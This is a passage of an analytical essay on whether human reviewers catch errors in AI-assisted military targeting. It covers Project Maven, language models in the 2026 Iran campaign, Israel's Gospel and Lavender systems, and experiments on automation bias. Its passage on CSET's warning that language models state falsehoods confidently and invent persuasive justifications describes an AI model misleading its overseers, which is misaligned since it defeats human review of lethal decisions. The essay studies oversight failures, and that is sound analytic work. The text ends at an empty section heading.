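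The commander has the most authority but often sees less of the original evidence than anyone else in the chain. The commander's brief gives the target, the estimate and the legal advice. Maven also ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack, and lets the user compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. This ranking doesn't help the commander decide whether to leave the truck alone, follow it or wait until night. The commander can still refuse approval or send a question back down the chain, though a question is more useful if someone has time to find a new answer.

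Once the commander approves, the user can order the strike from the same interface. The situation may have changed since the last image. A pilot or drone operator who can see the truck may notice a family beside it and stop the strike. With a cruise missile, nobody has that view, so the last useful check has to be made before launch or from another aircraft.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage from video and other reports, which Maven can store. Video can show that the truck burned but seldom shows who was in the warehouse. An assessor who records "target destroyed" has confirmed that the weapon hit the right coordinates, but not that the truck was a launcher. If developers train the software on such records, they could include wrong identifications labelled as correct.

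By this point at least four people may have approved the strike: an analyst, the officer who made the estimate, a lawyer and a commander. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same record, as at Minab.

### What is known about speed and staffing

Before Maven, people copied information between systems by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had taken eight or nine systems. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said his people had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Probasco points out that copying by hand also introduces mistakes. But each transfer gave another person a reason to look at the target, and a single platform removes some of those transfers.

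The best-known figure comes from Probasco, who reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Many consider that cell the most efficient in American history. The corps helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco watched one of the exercises and interviewed people involved between June 2023 and February 2024.

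The comparison sets 20 people in an exercise against 2,000 in a war. The Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, where a mistake kills nobody and the enemy doesn't adapt. The developers measured progress mainly by targeting efficiency, and the comparison includes no figure for accuracy. At least 21 companies also supplied the 20 people with software and AI. The result is good evidence that Maven saves labour, but it doesn't show whether 20 people reject bad targets as reliably as 2,000 did.

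Army leaders hoped to go further and reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said Maven can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour. That figure describes the software's output and doesn't show how quickly people can judge the recommendations.

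### AI in the 2026 war against Iran

American officials have become more specific about AI as the war has receded. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a March 2026 video that "advanced AI tools" had reduced some work from hours or days to seconds. He didn't name the tools. Stanley later said in a sworn court declaration that AI had helped the military send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. In September, according to Harper, he credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

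Official figures support the reported pace of strikes. Cooper (2026), in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services*, counted more than 13,500 strikes in those 38 days, or about 355 a day. His predecessor, the retired general Michael Kurilla, said that Central Command had built a system that could attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Maven's contribution to this speed is harder to establish. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show how it got the earlier figure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked about Maven's performance in the war.

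Press accounts based on unnamed sources go further in describing the role of language models. Several people familiar with American operations told Lyngaas that tools including Anthropic's language model Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Manson told Hendrix that Central Command had acknowledged using AI but had not named Maven. She said her own reporting had identified Maven, with both computer vision and Claude. An anonymous official told her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

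Stanley's declaration names a different model, a government version of Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Asia Times, the declaration says that Grok worked within Maven and made the 2,000 strikes possible. This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's account that Anthropic had powered Maven's language functions until then, and with an under secretary's remark that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Different units may have used different models, or the Pentagon, by then in dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, may have added Grok during the campaign. A sworn statement deserves more weight than an anonymous one, but Stanley's doesn't explain what Grok did.

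Some AI outputs are harder for analysts to check than others. A former technology chief of the Maven programme told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture, but might have to go through hundreds of detections to check a claim that trucks at a warehouse have behaved like a missile unit for three weeks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can state false information confidently and invent justifications for it. A well-written justification can therefore make a recommendation look easier to verify than it is.

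Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". None of these official statements gives the number of reviewers, the time they took or the share of nominations they rejected.

### Gospel and Lavender

There is testimony about what approval involved for two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender, though the Israeli military disputes much of it. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender, by most accounts, scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

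The Israeli military said on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and produces a recommendation for a human analyst. It said the aim was a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A match is good evidence if the analyst studies the building before seeing the recommendation, but much weaker evidence if the analyst starts from the recommendation and looks for reasons to agree. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 a day. An unnamed source told the Israeli magazine +972 that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

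Most of the public detail on Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), also in +972, which draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. It looked for features that known militants shared, such as membership of the same messaging groups or frequent changes of phone. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that after a check on a sample of names, the army allowed them to treat the list almost as an order, without examining the data behind each name.

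One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man. The armed groups have few or no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone suggested a mistake. The check could catch only this type of error. A male police officer, or a man who had inherited a militant's old phone, would have passed if Lavender had marked him.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

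Later reporting casts doubt on part of this denial. In April 2024 The Guardian described a recorded talk from the previous year by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He said his team had started with known Hamas members and used machine learning to find others like them, which is close to what the military had denied doing. He also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the practice, reported that the military once required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began.

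The recorded talk is the stronger evidence on what the software does, because an officer from a named unit gave it before the controversy. Outsiders have only conflicting accounts from the officers and the military about whether reviews took 20 seconds. Both accounts could be partly accurate, because a written rule may require an independent examination while a unit under pressure does a much shorter check. Records of when each reviewer opened and closed a file would largely settle the question, but the military has not published any.

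Fast target production may also lead armed forces to attack more lawful targets than they otherwise would. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone because they had moral doubts, saw no point in attacking, or had no time to find them. If people once identified 100 targets a year and software produces 50 a day, the time needed to find targets is no longer a limit. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, and he leaves open whether a force in a bitter urban war would have held back without the software. If he is right, reviewers need time to consider whether a lawful strike is worth making, as well as whether the target is correctly labelled.

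### How review time shrinks

If ten reviewers each have 600 minutes a day to check nominations, they can spend an average of 6 minutes on each of 1,000 nominations. If faster software raises the daily number to 3,000 and the headquarters adds no staff, the average falls to 2 minutes.

The average understates the problem because some nominations take much longer than others, for example when someone must find old images or telephone another agency. The last column of this table assumes that one item in 20 needs a full hour.

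| Nominations a day | Average time per item | Time per reviewer if two people must check each item | Time left for each ordinary item after the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| 3,000 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | None |

At 3,000 nominations, the 150 hard cases alone would take 9,000 minutes, more than the whole team has. The reviewers would have to leave some cases undecided or stop treating them as hard. A deadline makes the second choice tempting, and the daily total would not show it. To keep the original 6 minutes per nomination, the headquarters would need 30 reviewers or would have to send the current team only 1,000 nominations.

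The same calculation shows why the Lavender testimony matters. Ten such reviewers could get through 37,000 names in just over two days at 20 seconds per name, but would need 37 days at 6 minutes per name.

However, a shorter review doesn't always involve less thought. Cukor estimated that an hour of the old work contained less than two minutes of analysis. A reviewer who has all the data on one screen might therefore spend as long thinking about a target in two minutes as an earlier analyst did in an hour. This is the strongest argument for systems such as Maven, but it assumes that analysts learn nothing while collecting data. An analyst searching three archives for information about a warehouse, for example, may discover that it closed last year.

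### Reviewing summaries, translations and assessments

Most intelligence products don't nominate a target. Analysts also translate intercepted messages, summarise reports and assess what a foreign government may do, and software now helps with each of these tasks. According to CSIS, Maven includes a tool for analysing uploaded documents and another that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

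Reviewers can check a translation against the original only if they read the language. Otherwise they can judge only whether the English makes sense, and they will miss errors that read fluently. For example, if a militia commander says that his men should be ready on Thursday, God willing, but is translated as saying that they will be ready on Thursday, the reviewer can't tell from the English that he was expressing a hope.

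Summaries present a different difficulty because a reviewer may not notice what they omit. Suppose that software condenses 40 reports about an army brigade. Most describe soldiers loading trucks, but three describe the trucks coming back with the same loads that evening. The summary describes the brigade as preparing to leave its base and cites five reports. A reviewer who opens all five will find that every sentence in the summary is accurate. The summary omits the three reports that point to an exercise or a bluff, so the reviewer has no reason to look for them. At five minutes a report, reading all 40 would take more than three hours, and the summary was meant to save that work.

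American intelligence agencies have standards that make it easier to check what an analytic product includes. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent. Directive 206 requires citations and encourages a statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. But that statement can't cover a report that the drafter, or the drafter's software, never considered.

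The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. An analyst might judge that the brigade will probably leave, but have low confidence because the judgment depends on one informant. A score from image-recognition software measures neither. A score of 0.9 for "missile launcher" reflects how closely the truck matches the software's training examples, and it may not even mean that nine in ten such labels are right. It does not show whether the image is recent or whether the truck is a decoy. CSET adds that no amount of data can remove the uncertainty from some questions, such as what an enemy will do next. A reviewer should therefore distrust a product that turns a software score directly into "high confidence".

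People also leave things out when they summarise. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter white paper. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped caveats from the classified one and so misrepresented what analysts believed. Only officials with access to both documents could compare them. Someone who reviews a machine's summary without the underlying reports is in much the same position as the public was.

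Some products may now reach commanders without any such review. SoylentNews quotes Whitworth as saying that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. He said no human hands would take part in that template or its distribution, and he wanted to use it for more than targeting. His remark describes a plan and doesn't show how far the agency has carried it out. The plan would replace case-by-case approval with a pre-approved action, since people would approve the template once and the software would fill it in each time. An error would be easy to correct if the report only informed a morning briefing, but if the report became one of the sources linked to the truck beside the warehouse, the analyst validating that target could be relying on text that nobody had checked.

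## Why reviewers over-trust or reject machine advice

A person who checks a machine's output can still get the answer wrong. If software labels a truck carrying a crane as a missile launcher and an analyst accepts the label, the analyst makes an error of commission, which means acting on wrong machine advice. If the software fails to flag a real launcher and the analyst moves on, the analyst makes an error of omission, which means failing to act because the machine raised no alert. Automation bias can produce both errors. Reviewers can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is reliable enough to follow.

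Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that Aegis's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

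A reviewer can reach a bad result without being biased. If an analyst working alone identifies 70 per cent of trucks correctly and the software identifies 90 per cent, the analyst will usually do better by deferring, even though this means accepting some of the software's mistakes. To call reliance excessive, one has to know how reliable the software and the person each are, and whether the person had any way to spot the software's mistakes. Some of the best-known experiments omit some of this information.

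### Saving effort, sharing blame and looking for agreement

One explanation for over-trust is that deferring to a machine saves effort. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, trace this explanation to the psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor, who introduced the term "cognitive miser" in 1984 to describe people's habit of taking mental shortcuts. Checking a machine's label takes an analyst much longer than accepting it, and usually only confirms it. A tired analyst with 300 nominations still to clear has an obvious reason to skip the check.

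People may also defer because the machine appears to have authority. A score of 0.93 beside a yellow box looks like a measurement, even to an analyst who doesn't know what it measures. Some of this authority comes from the organisation that uses the software. If the headquarters has used a system for months, a junior analyst may assume that someone more expert has already tested it on trucks like this one.

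Dobos and colleagues add a motive that doesn't require any belief in the machine. In what they call moral buffering, people avoid guilt by sharing responsibility with the software or with those who authorised it. An analyst who wrongly overrules the software may have to explain the decision alone. The same motive could also lead analysts to reject the software's advice in a unit where everybody distrusts it, because there the analyst who followed it would be the one who has to explain.

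Another proposed mechanism is that reviewers look for evidence that confirms the machine's label. Once an analyst has read "missile launcher", a long shape under a tarpaulin starts to look like a missile. The analyst may then look for signs of a launcher, such as guards or heavy tyre tracks, and find both. But a busy warehouse has these too, so they don't help to tell a launcher from a lorry. The analyst can spend ten minutes on the image and end up more confident without having tested the label. If reviewers work like this, more time alone won't make them catch errors.

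### Early experiments in simulated cockpits

Psychologists began testing these ideas on flight simulators in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students several tasks to do at once, including watching a set of gauges and responding when a reading changed. Some students also had a computer aid that watched the gauges and recommended what to do. The students had learned in training that the gauges were always right. The aid was usually right, but the researchers made it fail a few times.

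Students with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it didn't announce, while students without an aid missed only about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it.

The omission result is especially persuasive because students with and without the aid saw the same gauges, so the large difference between the two groups must come from having the aid. The commission result has no comparison group, since students without the aid received no wrong advice, but students with the aid had the correct answer on the screen and knew how to read it.

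Professionals made similar errors. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported in 1998 that airline pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the other instruments showed it running normally. Many of the pilots later remembered seeing signs of a fire that had not been there. This would fit with people looking for confirmation, although it is hard to tell whether the pilots misread the instruments at the time or misremembered them afterwards.

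These experiments used simple aids that monitored a few readings, and nobody's life depended on the result. They show that people can overlook correct information in plain view when a machine contradicts it or gives no alert. The error rates don't apply to an analyst reviewing satellite images, who often has no gauge that is always right.

### Why a more reliable system can hide its errors

Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles a week and a team of reviewers spends 6 minutes checking each label, or 100 hours in total. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 labels a week are wrong, about one for each hour of checking. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, only one label is wrong in the whole 100 hours. Reviewers then get little practice at recognising errors and have good reason to expect the next label to be right.

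The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, such as a swimming pool labelled as a radar. Those left are more likely to involve close lookalikes, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher. Kahn and colleagues note in their West Point study that AI errors are currently often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this in 1993, again with a flight simulator. Forty people managed several tasks while an automatic system checked for faults. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system had become much worse at noticing when it missed a fault. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed the system's failures well whether or not its reliability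 varied. People therefore seem to move their attention to other work when they have no recent reason to watch a system.

Kahn and colleagues cite a later review, by Lyell and Coiera in 2016, which similarly reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied.

A more reliable system is still safer, even when its reviewer catches a smaller share of errors. In the example above, a reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 weekly errors lets 20 through, while the improved software makes only one error a week, even if nobody catches it. The danger is that commanders count the reviewer as a strong second check because the system has performed well, when that performance has weakened the check.

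### Knowing a little about AI

The simulator studies were small, and most had nothing to do with the armed forces. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with a military theme. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and France.

Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten trials, with 10 seconds for each of the easier ones and 7 for each of the harder ones. In most trials, after giving a first answer, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described each adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as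 still being tested and trained, and chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

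This is the shape they predicted, but the differences are modest and the top of the curve is based on few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

The outcome is also a poor measure of bias because it counts any change of answer after advice, whether the person corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing may reasonably change their answer on hearing that a well-tested algorithm gave a different one.

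Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Knowing more about AI may have helped people decide when to follow the advice, but those with more AI background may also simply have been better at recognising aircraft.

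The source of the advice mattered too. When the researchers described the adviser as well tested, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst. When they described it as still in training, people changed their answers more often for an algorithm. Whether the public trusts AI more or less than people therefore seems to depend on how well developed they think the adviser is.

### How often cadets followed wrong advice

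In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Two reported sets of error rates appear to disagree. In one, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the other, which adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the figures are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

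The two sets of rates differ mainly because the researchers used different denominators. The first set seems to include every easier trial with AI advice, although the researchers describe it as covering trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The totals are too large for that description. Each person did five easier trials, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, close to the 516 and 1,592 in the paper. In about half of these trials the advice was right, so nobody could make an error of commission. The second set includes only trials with wrong advice, so its rates are about twice as high.

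| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changes to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Those changes as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted prediction for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Those trials as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Those trials as a share of trials with right advice, if half had right advice | About 89% | About 90% |

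The second set is the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong, but it still understates the problem. Some participants had already given the same wrong answer that the AI then recommended. Because they had nothing to change, the researchers didn't count them as following the advice. The chance that a cadet would abandon a right answer when the AI contradicted it must therefore have been somewhat higher than 8.3 per cent.

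The figures for aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and they count participants as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Under that rule, a cadet who answered "enemy", heard the AI say "enemy" and kept the answer would count as rejecting the advice. The last row of the table suggests that the count includes many such cases. It is hard to believe that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations, especially as the cadets got 77 per cent of their practice trials right without help. If three-quarters of their first answers were right in these trials too, correct advice would have matched those answers in about 194 of the 258 cases, and only about 35 of the 229 supposed rejections would be real.

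The 44 and 45 per cent figures therefore can't support the researchers' conclusion that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. They also can't show whether cadets and civilians were equally averse to the advice. Counting only the trials in which correct advice contradicted the participant's first answer would settle both questions.

The difference in errors of commission is better supported. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians, don't overlap. The cause is harder to establish. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely known. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about AI, and that the average person's understanding has probably changed little. But they accept that some of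 the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects those three years. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. In the practice trials, the cadets did much better, with 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but five trials are a rough measure of skill.

Military education could still be part of the explanation. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to see many useful applications for it, but they were more doubtful about its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, whereas civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points.

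The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in training (4.6 per cent). It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign of good calibration, since people ought to give more weight to a better-tested system. In this experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had chosen the right and wrong answers at random. The cadets trusted a description they could not check, much as an analyst might trust a system because headquarters has approved it.

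The experiment did not test errors of omission. In trials without advice, participants gave one answer and could not reconsider it. No participant had to notice something the machine had failed to flag, which is where Skitka's students with an aid did much worse than those without one.

### When soldiers prefer a human source

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" among Israeli military personnel, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The study rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 people, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*.

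Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was clearest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether soldiers would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer people because of AI's limits.

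Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, and a large sample can detect a small effect. With two groups of 500 people, for example, a difference of about 6 percentage points in approval is enough to pass the usual statistical test. "Strong evidence" may therefore mean that the researchers are confident the gap exists, even if it is small.

It is also unclear which source the participants misjudged. Preferring a human officer is algorithm aversion only if the software was reliable enough to follow. If the officers and the software were equally accurate, the participants may have trusted the software too little or the officers too much. The strike on the school at Minab shows the harm that trusting people too much can cause, since reviewers there relied on a record that people had kept and failed to update.

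More caution about strikes that could kill many civilians may also be the right response to an unfamiliar source, since a mistaken strike can't be undone. Participants who demanded more from the software as the expected harm rose were acting as the law and common sense would suggest. It is unclear why their demands on the human officers rose less.

Explanations changed the result. The second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each recommendation, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's post. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two groups, and according to the abstract, explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This suggests that part of the aversion came from having nothing to evaluate. An intercepted call and two images would let a soldier form a judgment, rather than having to trust or refuse software that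 shows only "valid target".

But closing the gap doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Explanations help if they lead people to approve more correct recommendations and fewer wrong ones, but they do harm if they make every recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Comparing approval rates can't distinguish helpful explanations from harmful ones unless some recommendations are known to be wrong.

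The reader's comment also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If the comment describes the paper accurately, reviewers could respond differently to the same recommendation for reasons unrelated to the software or the target.

*AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) found that American officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions also depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical systems that differ in several features at once, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. The survey is useful evidence of what officers want from such systems, but it could not observe whether an officer who calls human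 oversight essential would still accept a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift.

### When advice made no detectable difference

In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy with a simulated weapon. Each trainee viewed 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, moving a crosshair with a mouse and clicking to shoot. Their orders were to protect friendly soldiers and to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The person in each clip might carry a rifle, pistol, camera or phone. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

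The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they could see for themselves. They add that their warning that labels could be wrong may have led some trainees to ignore the labels.

The trainees' own perception was not always a good guide. The published estimates for the clearer video in the first series of clips imply that, with everything else at its average, trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 29 per cent when the person carried a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have improved these decisions considerably, but the researchers detected no improvement.

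The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. For the same clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error allowed for odds of a right decision from about a third below average to half above it. The result is evidence against labels dominating people's judgment, but it doesn't show that they have no influence.

### Why the results differ

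The experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they asked people to do different things and counted different outcomes.

| Participants | Decision | Other evidence available | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator | How to respond to changing gauges | Gauges that were always right | Many errors of omission and commission |
| Civilians and cadets | Whether an aircraft was friendly | The picture and a guide to its features | Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians |
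| Israeli personnel | Whether to approve a strike | More source data in the second experiment | Fewer approvals when the source was software |
| Australian trainees | Whether to shoot a person on screen | The video itself | No detectable effect of labels |

Competing work probably explains part of the difference. The students had several tasks and the aid let them ignore one, whereas the Australian trainees only had to watch one person. This fits the 1993 finding that people noticed failures well when monitoring was their only job. Time pressure alone is a weaker explanation, since civilians and cadets had 10 seconds or less for each aircraft and still kept most of their first answers.

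The timing of the advice also matters. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the advice, so they had to change their minds to follow it if they disagreed. An analyst using Maven usually sees the yellow box at the same time as the truck and has no earlier answer to defend. The experiments may therefore underestimate how readily an analyst would accept a wrong label.

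People also had different information about how reliable their machine was. The students learned by using their aid that it was usually right, and the Australians were told beforehand that theirs might be wrong. The civilians and cadets were given only a phrase about testing, and the advice they received was wrong about half the time. They got no feedback after practice, so they had little chance to discover this.

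Finally, refusing had different consequences in the two experiments. An Israeli participant who refused a strike left things as they were, which is an easy choice when many civilians might die, whereas an Australian trainee who held fire might have let an attacker shoot a colleague. Reluctance to act can therefore look like distrust of software in one experiment and not appear in another, even if people view the software the same way.

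Reviewers probably do both, depending on the conditions. They are more likely to over-trust machine advice when they are busy, the system has a long record of success and checking is difficult. They are more likely to reject it when the possible harm is obvious and the software gives no reasons. No experiment here varied all of these conditions together, so this is an inference from separate results. Reviewers in a targeting headquarters may show both tendencies, refusing the one strike near a hospital and approving dozens that look routine with little checking.

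### From a survey to a war

Scenario surveys are good at isolating a cause. If researchers give two groups the same intelligence and tell only one that it came from software, any reliable difference in their answers comes from that statement. Real operations almost never allow such a comparison, because the targets that software nominates differ from those that people find.

A survey is much less useful for estimating how often reviewers fail in combat. The cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes, while in the 1993 experiment people's monitoring declined after about 20 minutes with a system whose reliability stayed constant. Reviewers in a war may use the same system for months. The cadets also saw wrong advice in about half the relevant trials, so they never experienced a failure after a long run of correct advice. The surveys were therefore very unlikely to produce the form of complacency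 that a reliable system is most likely to cause.

Nobody died because of a participant's answer, and it is hard to know how this changed behaviour. Real consequences may make people more careful, but they may also cause fear, exhaustion and anger, which could make people rely on the software or ignore it. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli participants acted differently because they knew researchers were watching, and contrasted their caution with reports of 20-second approvals for Lavender's recommendations.

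Both accounts could be true, because a soldier in an experiment decides alone, while a reviewer in a headquarters follows orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the individual operator's bias. An officer who personally distrusted Lavender's list, and would have been classed as sceptical in an experiment on individual judgment, might still have approved a name in 20 seconds because the unit treated the list almost as an order.

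## Whether human review catches machine errors

Two rates describe how well people check a machine's recommendations. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. Reviewers can raise the catch rate by rejecting more recommendations overall, so judging their performance requires both rates.

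Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes on buildings, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. Reviewers stop 40 of the wrong ones but also reject 45 of the 900 correct ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 40 per cent and the false override rate is 5 per cent. Review reduces the share of wrong recommendations from 10 per cent of all those made to 6.6 per cent of those approved.

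The reviewers do more harm than good only if rejecting 45 good strikes is worse than carrying out 40 bad ones, which is more likely when defending a ship under attack than when striking fixed buildings. A commander who looks only at the rejected targets may think the reviewers do more harm than good anyway, because more than half of the rejections are mistakes.

These reviewers approved 91.5 per cent of what they saw. Two very different teams could have the same approval rate.

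| Team | Wrong ones stopped | Correct ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers above | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| A team that rejects 85 at random | About 8 | About 77 | About 92 |
| A team that rejects only wrong ones | 85 | 0 | 15 |

A high approval rate can therefore come from good software, careless reviewers or both. To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to find out which recommendations were wrong, including those that reviewers approved. In war this often doesn't happen. If only 10 of the 60 wrong strikes in the example are ever discovered, the headquarters will believe it stopped 40 of 50 errors, a catch rate of 80 per cent.

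The result also depends on what counts as an error, and the rates here cover only mistakes about what the target is. A recommendation can identify a missile depot correctly and still propose a strike that achieves nothing. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says that forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that nobody asks the systems whether more strikes bring victory.

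### Errors that every reviewer shares

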